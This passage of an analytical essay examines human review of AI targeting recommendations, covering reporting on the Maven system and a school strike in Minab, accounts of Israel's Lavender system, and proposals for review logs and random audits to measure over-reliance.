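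Unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered an ordinary human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's unnamed sources went further, arguing that AI would probably have prevented it, since software could have noticed the new walls or found the school through an internet search. They said that analysts had put the compound on a target list long before the war, and that Maven was mostly useful for moving or unknown targets.

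Bloomberg's investigation in September 2026 attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, using records that still labelled it a Guard facility. They said some US Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Lists of proposed targets took minutes to prepare, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his personal assessment that a person had made the final decision.

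These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Analysts may have failed to update the label, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and reviewers may have accepted it. It is still unclear what would have happened without Maven. If the compound was already on the list and due for attack, a staff working by hand might have struck it too. If slower work would have led someone to look at a recent image, the software contributed by removing that opportunity. Determining which is true requires a record of who reviewed the target, when, and with what material.

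If Bloomberg's sources are right, Central Command's staff over-relied on Maven in this case, but that does not necessarily mean they judged badly. A reviewer who saw only the old label had little reason to object, and a second check against the same database would have added little assurance because it would have agreed with the first. A reviewer who could easily have opened recent images but did not is easier to fault.

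Other safeguards had also weakened. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level at which officers could authorize lethal force. The programme had called for maps of civilian presence before an attack. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the Minab site. As in Somalia, the technology and the rules changed at the same time, and their effects are even harder to separate with one strike than with Somalia's 217.

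Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying another Bloomberg report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. Staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's central databases, so an analyst has to act on what it flags.

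These changes address the reported failure directly because they add evidence that does not come from the old label. Their effect is unknown. Testers could measure it by planting outdated labels for known schools and clinics in an exercise, then counting how many the software flags, how many flags the analysts follow up, and how often the software wrongly flags a genuine target. If it flagged 30 percent of genuine targets, hurried analysts would soon learn to dismiss the flags.

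The inquiry that could resolve most of this remains unpublished. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. The newspaper's official source said the later delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. O'Connor reported on 26 November, 23 days after the elections, that the findings were still unreleased.

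### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The best-known account of very short human review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described an Israeli system of that name that marked people as suspected militants. One of the six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and had contributed nothing beyond his approval. According to Abraham's sources, the army had found about 90 percent of the names correct in a sample of several hundred, and officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each target.

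The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. This denial covers the system and its rules, but the officers described what people did in practice, and a unit can require independent examination while habitually checking targets for only 20 seconds.

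If the officer's account is accurate, the content of the check is more revealing than its length. Confirming that a person is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or has been given a militant's old telephone. The officer said he did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so either he had a great deal of other work or his superiors wanted the checks to be short, and longer shifts would not have improved the review.

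Neither Abraham's account nor the denial gives an override rate. With one, the 10 percent error rate could be used to calculate the minimum number of errors that passed review. For example, if reviewers rejected one recommendation in 100 and ten in 100 were wrong, they approved at least nine wrong ones. This calculation would not show whether the reviewers had any means of detecting the errors.

### What a review log would have to contain

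A low override rate does not show whether reviewers let errors through unless the error rate is also known. A 20-second approval is also hard to interpret, because it may be the last of several checks or concern an object that anyone could recognize. However, if comparing old and new satellite images takes two minutes, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds did not make that comparison.

An invented log of three recommendations illustrates what each entry adds:

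| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Strike a missile launcher | Strike a command post | Strike a command post |
| Evidence opened | Live video | None | File with a ten-year-old photograph |
| Time spent | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Decision | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Verified truth | Missile launcher | Command post | Clinic |

The override rate is zero, and two of the three reviews were very short. The only case of over-reliance is Target C, which got the longest review. The reviewer of Target B was right but had checked nothing, and someone who always worked that way would accept any error. An analyst looking only at outcomes would miss this problem, while review times alone would draw attention to the wrong targets. The log should also list any available evidence the reviewer did not open. The remedy for Target C is better review if a recent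 image of the clinic was on file, and better intelligence if not.

Maven could probably record most of this automatically. CSIS describes a single interface in which a user selects a detected target, compares weapons, orders the strike and watches its effects. The interface cannot verify the facts of a strike, though, and militaries often fail to investigate them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whether a person or a machine made the decision.

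Official investigations sometimes quantify harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, on the 2025 bombing of Yemen. But investigators usually look into strikes someone has complained about, so errors in places without witnesses or journalists go uncounted. A random sample would avoid this. If investigators examined 300 strikes chosen at random and found no mistaken targets, the true rate of mistakes would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 130 mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 strikes.

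Checking only after a strike also leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected, and it comes too late to protect the people in the building. A commander could instead send a random sample of one in 20 approved targets to a separate team that has fresh images and can't see Maven's recommendation. For 1,000 approved targets, that means 50 extra reviews. If 2 percent of approved targets relied on outdated labels, the sample would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and the team could stop that strike if it recognized the error. The team could also check a sample of rejected targets to find out how often reviewers turn down good recommendations. Comparing its findings with the logged evidence and times would show which kinds of review catch errors.
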